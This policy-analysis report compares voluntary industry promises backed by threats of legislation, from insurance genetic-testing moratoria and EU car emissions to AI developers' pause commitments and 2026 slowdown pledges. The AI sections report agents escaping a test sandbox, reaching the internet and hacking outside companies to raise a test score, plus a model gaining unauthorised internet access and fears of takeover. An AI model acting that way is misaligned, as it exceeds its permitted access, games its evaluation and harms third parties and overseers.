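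The expiry dates gave the government regular chances to demand better terms, but they also made the promise less useful. A person who took a test might have to disclose the result if the moratorium lapsed. The Genomics Education Programme's *Counselling the code*, guidance for health service staff, states that this uncertainty contributed to many patients delaying or declining tests. It would be better if the promise were open-ended and the government set a date for deciding whether to legislate.

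Under the current code, insurers can ask for the result of only one predictive test, for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life cover. The UK government's *Code on genetic testing and insurance 3 year review 2025* reports that insurers have not applied to add another test in over 20 years. Perhaps they lose little by ignoring the results of other tests, or perhaps they think applying to add one would revive the demand for a law.

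Compliance is also hard to judge from outside, because the government and the insurers' association publish the compliance reports together, so the industry helps to assess itself. Tiller, McInerney-Leo and colleagues (2021), in *Study protocol*, cite research in which some people still reported difficulty getting insurance after the British moratorium began. The British case shows that a government can keep a promise and a threat formally in place for a long time. But because the threat never clearly went away, we can't tell from this case whether insurers would have behaved differently without it.

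### Australia tests a promise and replaces it

The Australian committee that called for a ban in 2018 wanted an arrangement similar to Britain's, and also wanted the government to monitor compliance and consider legislation if necessary. But the Financial Services Council, then the life insurers' trade body, introduced a moratorium in July 2019 without a government agreement or official oversight.

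The Australian moratorium was much narrower than the British one. Insurers could still use genetic test results when an applicant's total cover exceeded A$500,000 for death or permanent disability, A$200,000 for critical illness, or A$4,000 a month for lost income. Exceeding one limit removed the protection from the whole application. For example, someone who applied for A$5,000 a month of income cover and A$100,000 of critical illness cover could have a test result counted against them for both.

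The Australian industry's moratorium was at first due to end in June 2024, but the government had set no date for its own decision. The industry later made the moratorium indefinite by adding it to its code of practice.

The government funded an independent evaluation, A-GLIMMER, which ran from 2020 to 2023. Researchers led by Monash University used a "realist" design, meant to find out what works for whom and in what circumstances. They took the moratorium's aims from the 2018 inquiry, such as reducing patients' fears and eliminating discrimination, and worked out what meeting them would require. People would need to know about the moratorium and trust it, and insurers would need to follow it. The researchers gathered evidence through surveys and interviews with patients, the public, health professionals, genetic researchers and financial advisers.

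| Group surveyed | Approximate number | Wanted legislation | Another finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 166 | 93% | 88% still had concerns about discrimination |
| Patients who had taken or been offered a test | 367 | 88% | 16% had heard of the moratorium |
| Genetic researchers | 60 | 86% | 60% said insurers' possible use of results hindered recruitment |
| General public | 950 | 78% | 3% knew of the moratorium |

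The shares wanting legislation come from Monash University's *Laws needed to prevent gene-based life insurance discrimination*, which announced the final results in June 2023. The moratorium could hardly have reduced the public's interest in a law, because almost nobody had heard of it. The health professionals' answers are more informative because most of them knew about it. About three-quarters said it had resolved some of their concerns, yet nearly all still wanted a law. They had also seen a real voluntary programme at work, whereas the programmes that satisfied many people in the American experiments were hypothetical.

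Support for a law is not evidence that insurers broke their promise, though. *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* (Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues, 2023) reports patients' own experiences. Of 51 people who had run into difficulties over a test result and gave details, 12 said it had happened after the moratorium began. One was a 43-year-old woman with a genetic variant that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. An insurer refused her life cover without explanation, although she had never had cancer, had had her ovaries removed and was having regular breast scans. However, some of the 12 may have applied for more cover than the limits allowed, in which case insurers could use the results without breaking the law or their own rules.

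The final evaluation also found that some insurers had asked applicants about genetic tests when the moratorium did not allow it. The evaluation did not name those insurers, according to Insurance Business' *CALI responds to calls for ban on genetic test results*. Applicants had no effective way to enforce the moratorium or get redress.

The Actuaries Institute's *Genetics and Life Insurance* questions whether the research was strong enough to support the evaluation's call for a legal ban. It notes that 76% of the patients surveyed had received an adverse test result, and only half had ever tried to get life insurance. Tiller and colleagues accept that people strongly interested in the subject were more likely to respond, but add that those most afraid of discrimination may avoid genetics services altogether. The evaluation gives good evidence that the moratorium failed to reassure people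 and some evidence of breaches, but it doesn't show how common the breaches were.

The government consulted the public in late 2023 and announced a total ban in September 2024. It consulted again on the details in February 2025. An election followed in May, and a bill went to a Senate committee in November. Parliament passed it on 1 April 2026. A bill drafted in advance might have saved much of the 14 months between the announcement and the committee stage, though not the interruption for the election.

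The ban took effect on 8 October 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), insurers may no longer ask for genetic test results or use them to decide whether to offer life cover, or on what terms, however large the policy. They also may not ask whether a person has had a test. They can still consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed, and they can use a favourable result if the applicant volunteers it and consents in writing. Cueto's *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (2026) reports that the financial regulator enforces the ban, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million. The government must review the law every five years.

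By then insurers had largely stopped resisting a ban. Their new trade body, the Council of Australian Life Insurers, welcomed the bill, partly because it let them keep asking about diagnosed conditions and family history. Their support suggests that the ban would cost them less than critics of such laws had feared, or that they preferred a clear rule to further argument. Financial advisers, however, warned that premiums might rise for everyone.

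The ban does not automatically help people who already pay more because of a test result. A minister said he would work with insurers on this, but Jane Tiller, who led the evaluation, told the Senate committee that she knew of no progress and was wary of relying on voluntary action again.

### The European car agreement

In July 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that the new cars its members sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The average for all new cars in 1995 had been about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission, which drafts European laws, said it intended to propose legislation if the European companies missed the target or made too little progress.

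Progress was measured better under this agreement than under either insurance moratorium. From 2000, European law required governments to collect data on new cars' emissions, so the Commission could follow progress every year. The agreement also had an intermediate goal of 165 to 170 grams by 2003, which the industry met.

Meeting the intermediate goal may have made the threat seem less urgent than it should have. By 2004 the average for all new cars in the 15 older member states was about 163 grams. It had fallen by 23 grams in nine years, about 2.6 a year, and would have to fall by another 23 in four years, nearly 6 a year, to reach the final goal. Much of the early improvement came from selling more diesel cars, which was hard to sustain indefinitely, and buyers were choosing heavier and more powerful models.

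The association had also promised an average across its members, with no target for each company. A maker of large cars could leave the reductions to makers of small ones, as economic models of free riding predict. The Commission could see that the group was falling behind, but it couldn't hold any one company responsible because none had made a promise of its own.

In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the voluntary approach would not succeed, and that December it proposed a law. The average for new cars in 2008 was about 154 grams, so the industry had made roughly 70% of the promised cut. About 5 grams of the cut came in 2008, after the Commission had proposed the law. Carmakers may have started preparing for the law, but high fuel prices and new national car taxes also encouraged people to buy smaller cars that year.

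In April 2009, the European Union adopted Regulation 443/2009, which set an average emissions target for new cars of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The target was phased in from 2012 and applied to all new cars from 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and if it missed that target it would have to pay up to €95 per excess gram for every car it sold. The official average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years before the target applied in full.

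Some of that improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that real-world emissions were less than 10% above the official figures in 2001 but about 40% above them by the mid-2010s. Manufacturers had learned to get low readings from the official test. A binding law with heavy penalties made a good test result more valuable, and the measurements that had shown manufacturers missing their earlier promise became a less reliable check on whether they were meeting the law.

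### What it costs to carry out a threat

The Australian ban cost the government little money. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee reports that, according to the official memorandum on the bill, the ban would have no effect on public finances and would impose only short-term compliance costs on companies. The three-year evaluation, two consultations and time in Parliament took more effort. Maintaining a threat also takes work. British officials have spent more than twenty years monitoring and renegotiating an agreement, and a law might have taken less of their time. The car regulation required more political effort, because countries that made large cars disagreed with those that made small ones about how to share the burden.

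Delay probably did the greater harm in both cases where a law followed. Australia took just over seven years to get from moratorium to enforceable ban, and during that time some patients put off tests that could have helped them. Europe took about thirteen and a half years to get from the carmakers' promise to the first binding targets, and inefficient cars sold in those years stayed on the road long afterwards.

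Companies can gain from such a delay even if they expect to break their promise. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a law that would cost a company 100 today costs it about 51 in present value if delayed by seven years, and about 28 if delayed by thirteen and a half. Neither the Australian nor the European law punished companies for breaking their earlier promises. The threat would have been stronger if missing a target had led to a stricter law than the one companies had originally avoided, or if the law had been ready to take effect as soon as the deadline passed.

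Whether carrying out a threat counts as a failure depends on what the government wanted from it. The European agreement failed as a substitute for legislation, but the Commission carried out its threat, which gave companies more reason to believe the next one. Australia's government had made no comparable threat itself in 2019. It later followed a parliamentary committee's advice after an evaluation it had funded, and insurers learned that a promise nobody trusted would not protect them indefinitely.

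A threat that never has to be carried out is harder to assess. British insurers may have kept their promise because ministers were ready to legislate or because it cost them little, or they may only appear to have kept it because no independent evaluator looked closely enough to find serious breaches. Australia could tell that its moratorium was inadequate largely because it had asked people outside the industry to check.

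## Did AI developers' early pause promises have a law behind them?

British insurers and European carmakers made their promises to governments that had openly mentioned legislation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first AI company to promise a conditional pause, and no government had told it what would happen if it broke that promise. It made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, and withdrew most of the promise on 24 February 2026.

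The policy is a safety framework, in which a developer sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Eleven other companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund, researchers at the institute GovAI.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) based its policy loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each higher AI Safety Level (ASL) required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic placed its existing models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

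Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it couldn't provide the safeguards that a model's level required. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and each time a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give warning roughly a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, it would not resume training until the protections against theft and escape were in place.

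A pause like this costs less at first than one that takes a product off the market. Customers would keep the models they already had, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. But the cost would grow as rivals released better models, and the policy set no limit on how long a pause might last.

This first version made little allowance for rivals. A footnote ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. But Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's mission, and no regulator could enforce the promise.

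Anthropic encouraged people to take the pause seriously. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended such policies in the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. He described a future in which developers would promise to stop at set capability levels and resume only after meeting set safety targets.

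### An exception for reckless rivals

METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advised Anthropic. A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the general idea and proposed a much wider exception.

METR worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones raced ahead. It suggested that a developer might continue past the point it considered safe if the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive campaigning for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep pressing for limits on every developer, including itself.

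This is close to the bridging effect, except that the developer also campaigns for the law that would bind its rivals. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop responsible scaling policies, made the same point in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* and expected the policies to help bring about effective rules.

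When Anthropic made its original promise to pause, in September 2023, AI developers had some reason to expect a law. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had just proposed licensing the developers of advanced AI, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Anthropic described its commitments as being in the spirit of policy proposals emerging in Britain, the EU and the United States. The promise could therefore have been a response to the threat of legislation. But the American proposals were still vague, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, so conviction explains the promise at least as well.

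### The Seoul commitments and OpenAI's clause

Eight months later, many of Anthropic's rivals made a similar promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of safety commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme circumstances.

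On paper, this gave companies the assurance about their rivals that METR had thought was missing. But each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. American food companies had been similarly free to define "healthier" products for themselves, and their first pledges changed very little.

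Governments could have reduced that freedom. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. More companies joined the Seoul commitments around that time, but no government threatened a penalty for breaking them.

Meanwhile, developers were adding wider exceptions to their frameworks. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's exception grew in the second version of its policy, which took effect in October 2024. By May 2025, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and invest significantly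 in persuading the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Unlike METR and Anthropic, OpenAI did not make lobbying for regulation one of its conditions. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause's critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

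Both companies' exceptions depend on how much one company adds to the existing risk. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second may seem to add little, so the first careless release makes it easier for every other company to relax its own commitments. METR's version has the same weakness, but using it would be more embarrassing, because the company would have to tell the authorities that its own work was unsafe.

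### What the laws would compel

California came closest to putting a law behind these promises. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon, the bill would have barred them from releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and testing. It would therefore have required them to delay release but not to pause training.

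Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. Anthropic's wider exception took effect about two weeks later. The rewrite needed the board's approval, so it had probably begun well before the veto, although the timing looks as if Anthropic loosened its commitment because the threat of legislation had faded.

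The two companies' lobbying is better evidence of what they wanted. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken it, partly by limiting the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic seems to have wanted a law, though a milder one than Wiener had proposed.

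A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 thus requires companies to follow their own rules without specifying what they must be. If a company put a pause promise in its framework, California could enforce the promise until the company removed it.

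The companies also keep their legal duties in separate documents from their voluntary policies. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. It is therefore unclear whether California could enforce a pause that a company promised only in its voluntary policy.

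New York legislators passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the bill closer to California's law. From January 2027, the amended act will require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

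The European Union went furthest towards compelling a pause. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for what is acceptable, although regulators can question those criteria. The Act's duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026.

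Federal politicians were also trying to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. Republicans failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill, and in December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, but this one gave developers another reason to doubt that states would pass stricter laws.

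| Measure | Position in spring 2026 | Does it compel a pause? | Must developers follow their own framework? | Must they publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | It would have blocked risky releases, but not training | It would have required this | A redacted copy |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes, but they can change it | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | No | Yes, but they can change it | Yes |
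| EU code | Duties apply, fines not yet available | Yes, if the signatory finds the risk unacceptable | Yes, for signatories | A summary where needed, with the full version going to regulators |
| Federal preemption attempts | Failed in Congress, executive order in effect | No | No | No |

AI developers faced more legal requirements in February 2026 than in September 2023. But US state laws mostly required companies to do what they were already doing. Provisions that would have stopped companies from releasing dangerous models failed in California and were dropped from New York's law.

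### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic had never needed to pause under its policy. It applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025 and found the burden reasonable. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the security standard to no longer require protecting models against theft by employees with access to the systems that store them. Anthropic argued that the risks at that level did not justify such protection. The change was small, but it shows the company could adjust a standard shortly before having to meet it.

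The safeguards for later levels looked much harder to put in place. When it published version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons that together made the old promise unworkable.

First, the evidence of danger was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it couldn't say with confidence when a model had crossed one.

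Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments cared more about competitiveness and growth. Its third reason was that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

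Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI or weapons. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

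Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of such a competitor and needs two years to build adequate safeguards. Under the first promise, it would delay about three months at most and could then continue without the safeguards. The old policy would have required it to wait two years, unless it used its exception. Anthropic argues that if it waited, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

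Even these promises depend on information about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough to tell whether either situation applies. A law that made every developer prove its safety measures to a regulator would supply much of that information. Anthropic thinks independent oversight of all leading developers is probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

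Anthropic replaced the dropped promise with a commitment to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. Williams and Freund welcome the extra openness but note that the company still largely assesses itself. The new policy requires outside experts to review the risk reports only in certain circumstances. Closer monitoring was associated with better compliance among American factories, but the agency that inspected those factories could fine them.

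In April 2026 Anthropic revised the policy again, after readers questioned some of its wording. Version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the two promises don't cover. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said it had always been free to pause when it thought this appropriate. A company doesn't need a policy to be free to pause, so the new wording signals an intention but doesn't restore the promise.

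### Did weaker prospects for regulation cause the change?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote on the day of its release that its main purpose was to correct flaws in the policy's design. He wrote that the poor prospects for sufficient regulation were already known, and he does not think a new realisation about them prompted the revision. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025.

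That date rules out some explanations, because the House did not vote to block state AI laws until May 2025 and SB 53 did not yet require safety frameworks. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 five months earlier, and in January President Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report their safety tests to the government. Karnofsky's date is therefore consistent with a fading threat of regulation, though he gives a different main reason.

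Karnofsky was most concerned about the policy's effect on Anthropic's own judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could force the company to stop for years, so staff had a strong incentive to find that the model had not. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. This problem would exist whatever Congress did, although a regulator or independent tester could reduce it by making the decision instead.

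Regulation still plays an important part in his account. He recalled that one approach to the higher thresholds was to improve security gradually and hope that the strictest requirements wouldn't apply soon, either because AI progressed slowly or because regulation imposed a pause on everyone. He had also hoped that policies like Anthropic's would help build agreement on strong rules. He may be right that no recent political event caused the revision, but the old policy was still partly a bet on laws that were never passed.

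At least one defender of the original policy told critics that such policies had always depended heavily on leading to regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

Critics found Karnofsky's explanation too convenient. Several said that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had relied on the promise, even when choosing their careers. The policy's original text supports them, since it explicitly committed Anthropic to pausing. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise, but notes that it could always revise the policy. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a promise to pause is meant for situations where pausing is hard, and it offers little protection if the company can withdraw it then.

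Other critics objected that Anthropic was treating politics as beyond its control, when a leading AI company could help change public opinion by saying clearly that a pause was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic had done more than most of its rivals to support regulation. It opposed the ten-year block on state laws, endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favoured AI regulation. But the laws it endorsed would not have forced any company to pause.

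One critic asked why Anthropic needed to wait for regulation, since developers were already supposed to proceed only when risks were acceptable under the EU code. The code is the best counterexample to the idea that no law backed a pause. The likely answer is that each company chooses its own criteria, so Anthropic could not be sure that a rival following the code would stop at the same point.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but later came to see it more positively. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also worry that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks.

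### Was a deterrent missing, or an assurance about rivals?

The deterrent was certainly missing by February 2026. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without breaking a law, and no bill with a realistic chance of passing in the United States would have imposed a pause as a penalty. It risked its reputation with people who cared about the promise, but that harm, though real, was far smaller than the harm of stopping for years.

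That absence better explains why the revision was possible than why Anthropic wanted it. If Anthropic had promised a pause to avoid a law, it should have been pleased when laws became less likely. But it campaigned for some of them, though its attempt to soften SB 1047 suggests that it also feared a strict one.

The lack of assurance about rivals fits Anthropic's behaviour more closely. The company gave competition as the main reason for its new structure, and it still promises to delay when competitors are far behind or equally careful. It evidently didn't regard the Seoul commitments as enough, even though most of its main rivals had signed them. A credible law binding Anthropic and its rivals would have addressed this concern, but a threat aimed only at Anthropic would have left it falling behind.

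So both were missing, and the assurance probably mattered more for Anthropic. That may not be true for a developer that opposes regulation. OpenAI's clause also concerns rivals, but the company's opposition to SB 1047 suggests that it had more to fear from a strict state law. The veto removed that threat before OpenAI wrote the clause.

A law would have solved the problem of ambiguous evidence only if it settled who had to prove what. A regulator that had to show a model was dangerous before ordering a pause would have faced the same unclear biology results as Anthropic, but if developers had to show that their models were safe, those results would have been a reason to stop.

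## Did the AI slowdown promises of 2026 follow a threat of legislation?

Anthropic saw little prospect of regulation in February 2026, when it withdrew most of its promise to pause. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the day he said so. They called this "pacing", which means slowing the growth of models' capabilities without stopping it.

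No American law required the AI companies to slow down. But some members of Congress wanted such a law, an election was approaching, and AI agents had recently broken into other companies' computers during tests. Any of these might have prompted the promises, so the table lists them separately.

| 2026 | Incidents and warnings | What companies and their staff did | Politics and law |
|---|---|---|---|
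| June | Anthropic warns that AI may soon build its own successors | Amodei asks for binding rules | An executive order leads to voluntary federal reviews of models |
| July | OpenAI reveals that its agents hacked outside companies | OpenAI pauses some work, and AI company staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Reviews remain voluntary |
| August | OpenAI finds that its Astra model may have critical hacking abilities | OpenAI slows work on Astra and announces a two-week training pause | Members of Congress call for new controls |
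| 1–12 September | An Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning | Amodei calls for a slowdown and rivals endorse it | Senator Bernie Sanders pushes to outlaw the most advanced AI |
| 13–30 September | An OpenAI model gains unauthorised internet access | OpenAI pauses training again, and six companies sign a White House accord | Opponents block a bill for mandatory reviews |
| October | — | Anthropic starts working with embedded evaluators | The FTC confirms a probe of Anthropic and OpenAI |
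| November | — | Anthropic delays its next model and adopts a 14-day wait | Democrats win Congress, and California sues OpenAI |
| December | — | The accord's signatories agree deadlines | Democrats prepare to take control in January |

### Before September

In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two months later, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos had put the risks beyond doubt. Until then, Anthropic had supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, partly because nothing stronger had seemed possible. He now wanted rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological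 weapons, loss of human control and automated research that could worsen the other three), and the government could block a model that failed.

Amodei made this request before the summer's break-ins and while the threat of legislation was weak. An executive order of 2 June had led to federal reviews of advanced models, but companies took part voluntarily and the process was confidential. In September, a group of policy advocates was still asking President Trump to publish the rules (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

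In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not promise to slow down themselves, and explained that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

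OpenAI disclosed the most serious incident on 21 July. Its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restarted this work piece by piece under stricter controls.

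The next pause had a different cause. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

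OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research. Its new monitoring also used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The pause was only partial, since smaller training runs continued, but it was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI did not use the framework's exception for reckless rivals. It therefore kept a promise in its safety framework, at least in part, when no federal law required it to.

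### Nine hours in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought that a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, might take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

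His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Berkowitz (2026) recorded the responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). None of the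 three said how much his company would slow down.

The midterm elections were 51 days away. Legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so that they could act on AI, and Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and for new safety rules. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised him on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules written to suit themselves.

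### The accord and the blocked bill

On 29 September opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made federal review of advanced models mandatory. The same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

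Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use.
- A team inside the company checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

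These measures could make a slowdown easier to verify, but none of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and committed to them regardless. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The signatories disagreed with some of Trump's allies about what should follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks treated it as evidence that companies were already accepting responsibility. The day's events look like pre-emption by self-regulation, because a voluntary programme took the place of a mandatory one before anyone knew whether the voluntary one worked. The accord also had wide membership, the factor that mattered most in the experiments on voluntary programmes. But the administration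 already opposed new rules, so the bill might have failed even without the accord.

The accord at first had no timetable. On 3 December the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, although the accord remained nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to write standards for their controls and form the committees that will review their compliance. The companies face no stated consequence for missing a deadline. They had still not fully defined which "critical areas" the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

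### Fourteen days instead of sixty

Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. In it he proposed a federal law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and allow the government to block the training or use of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

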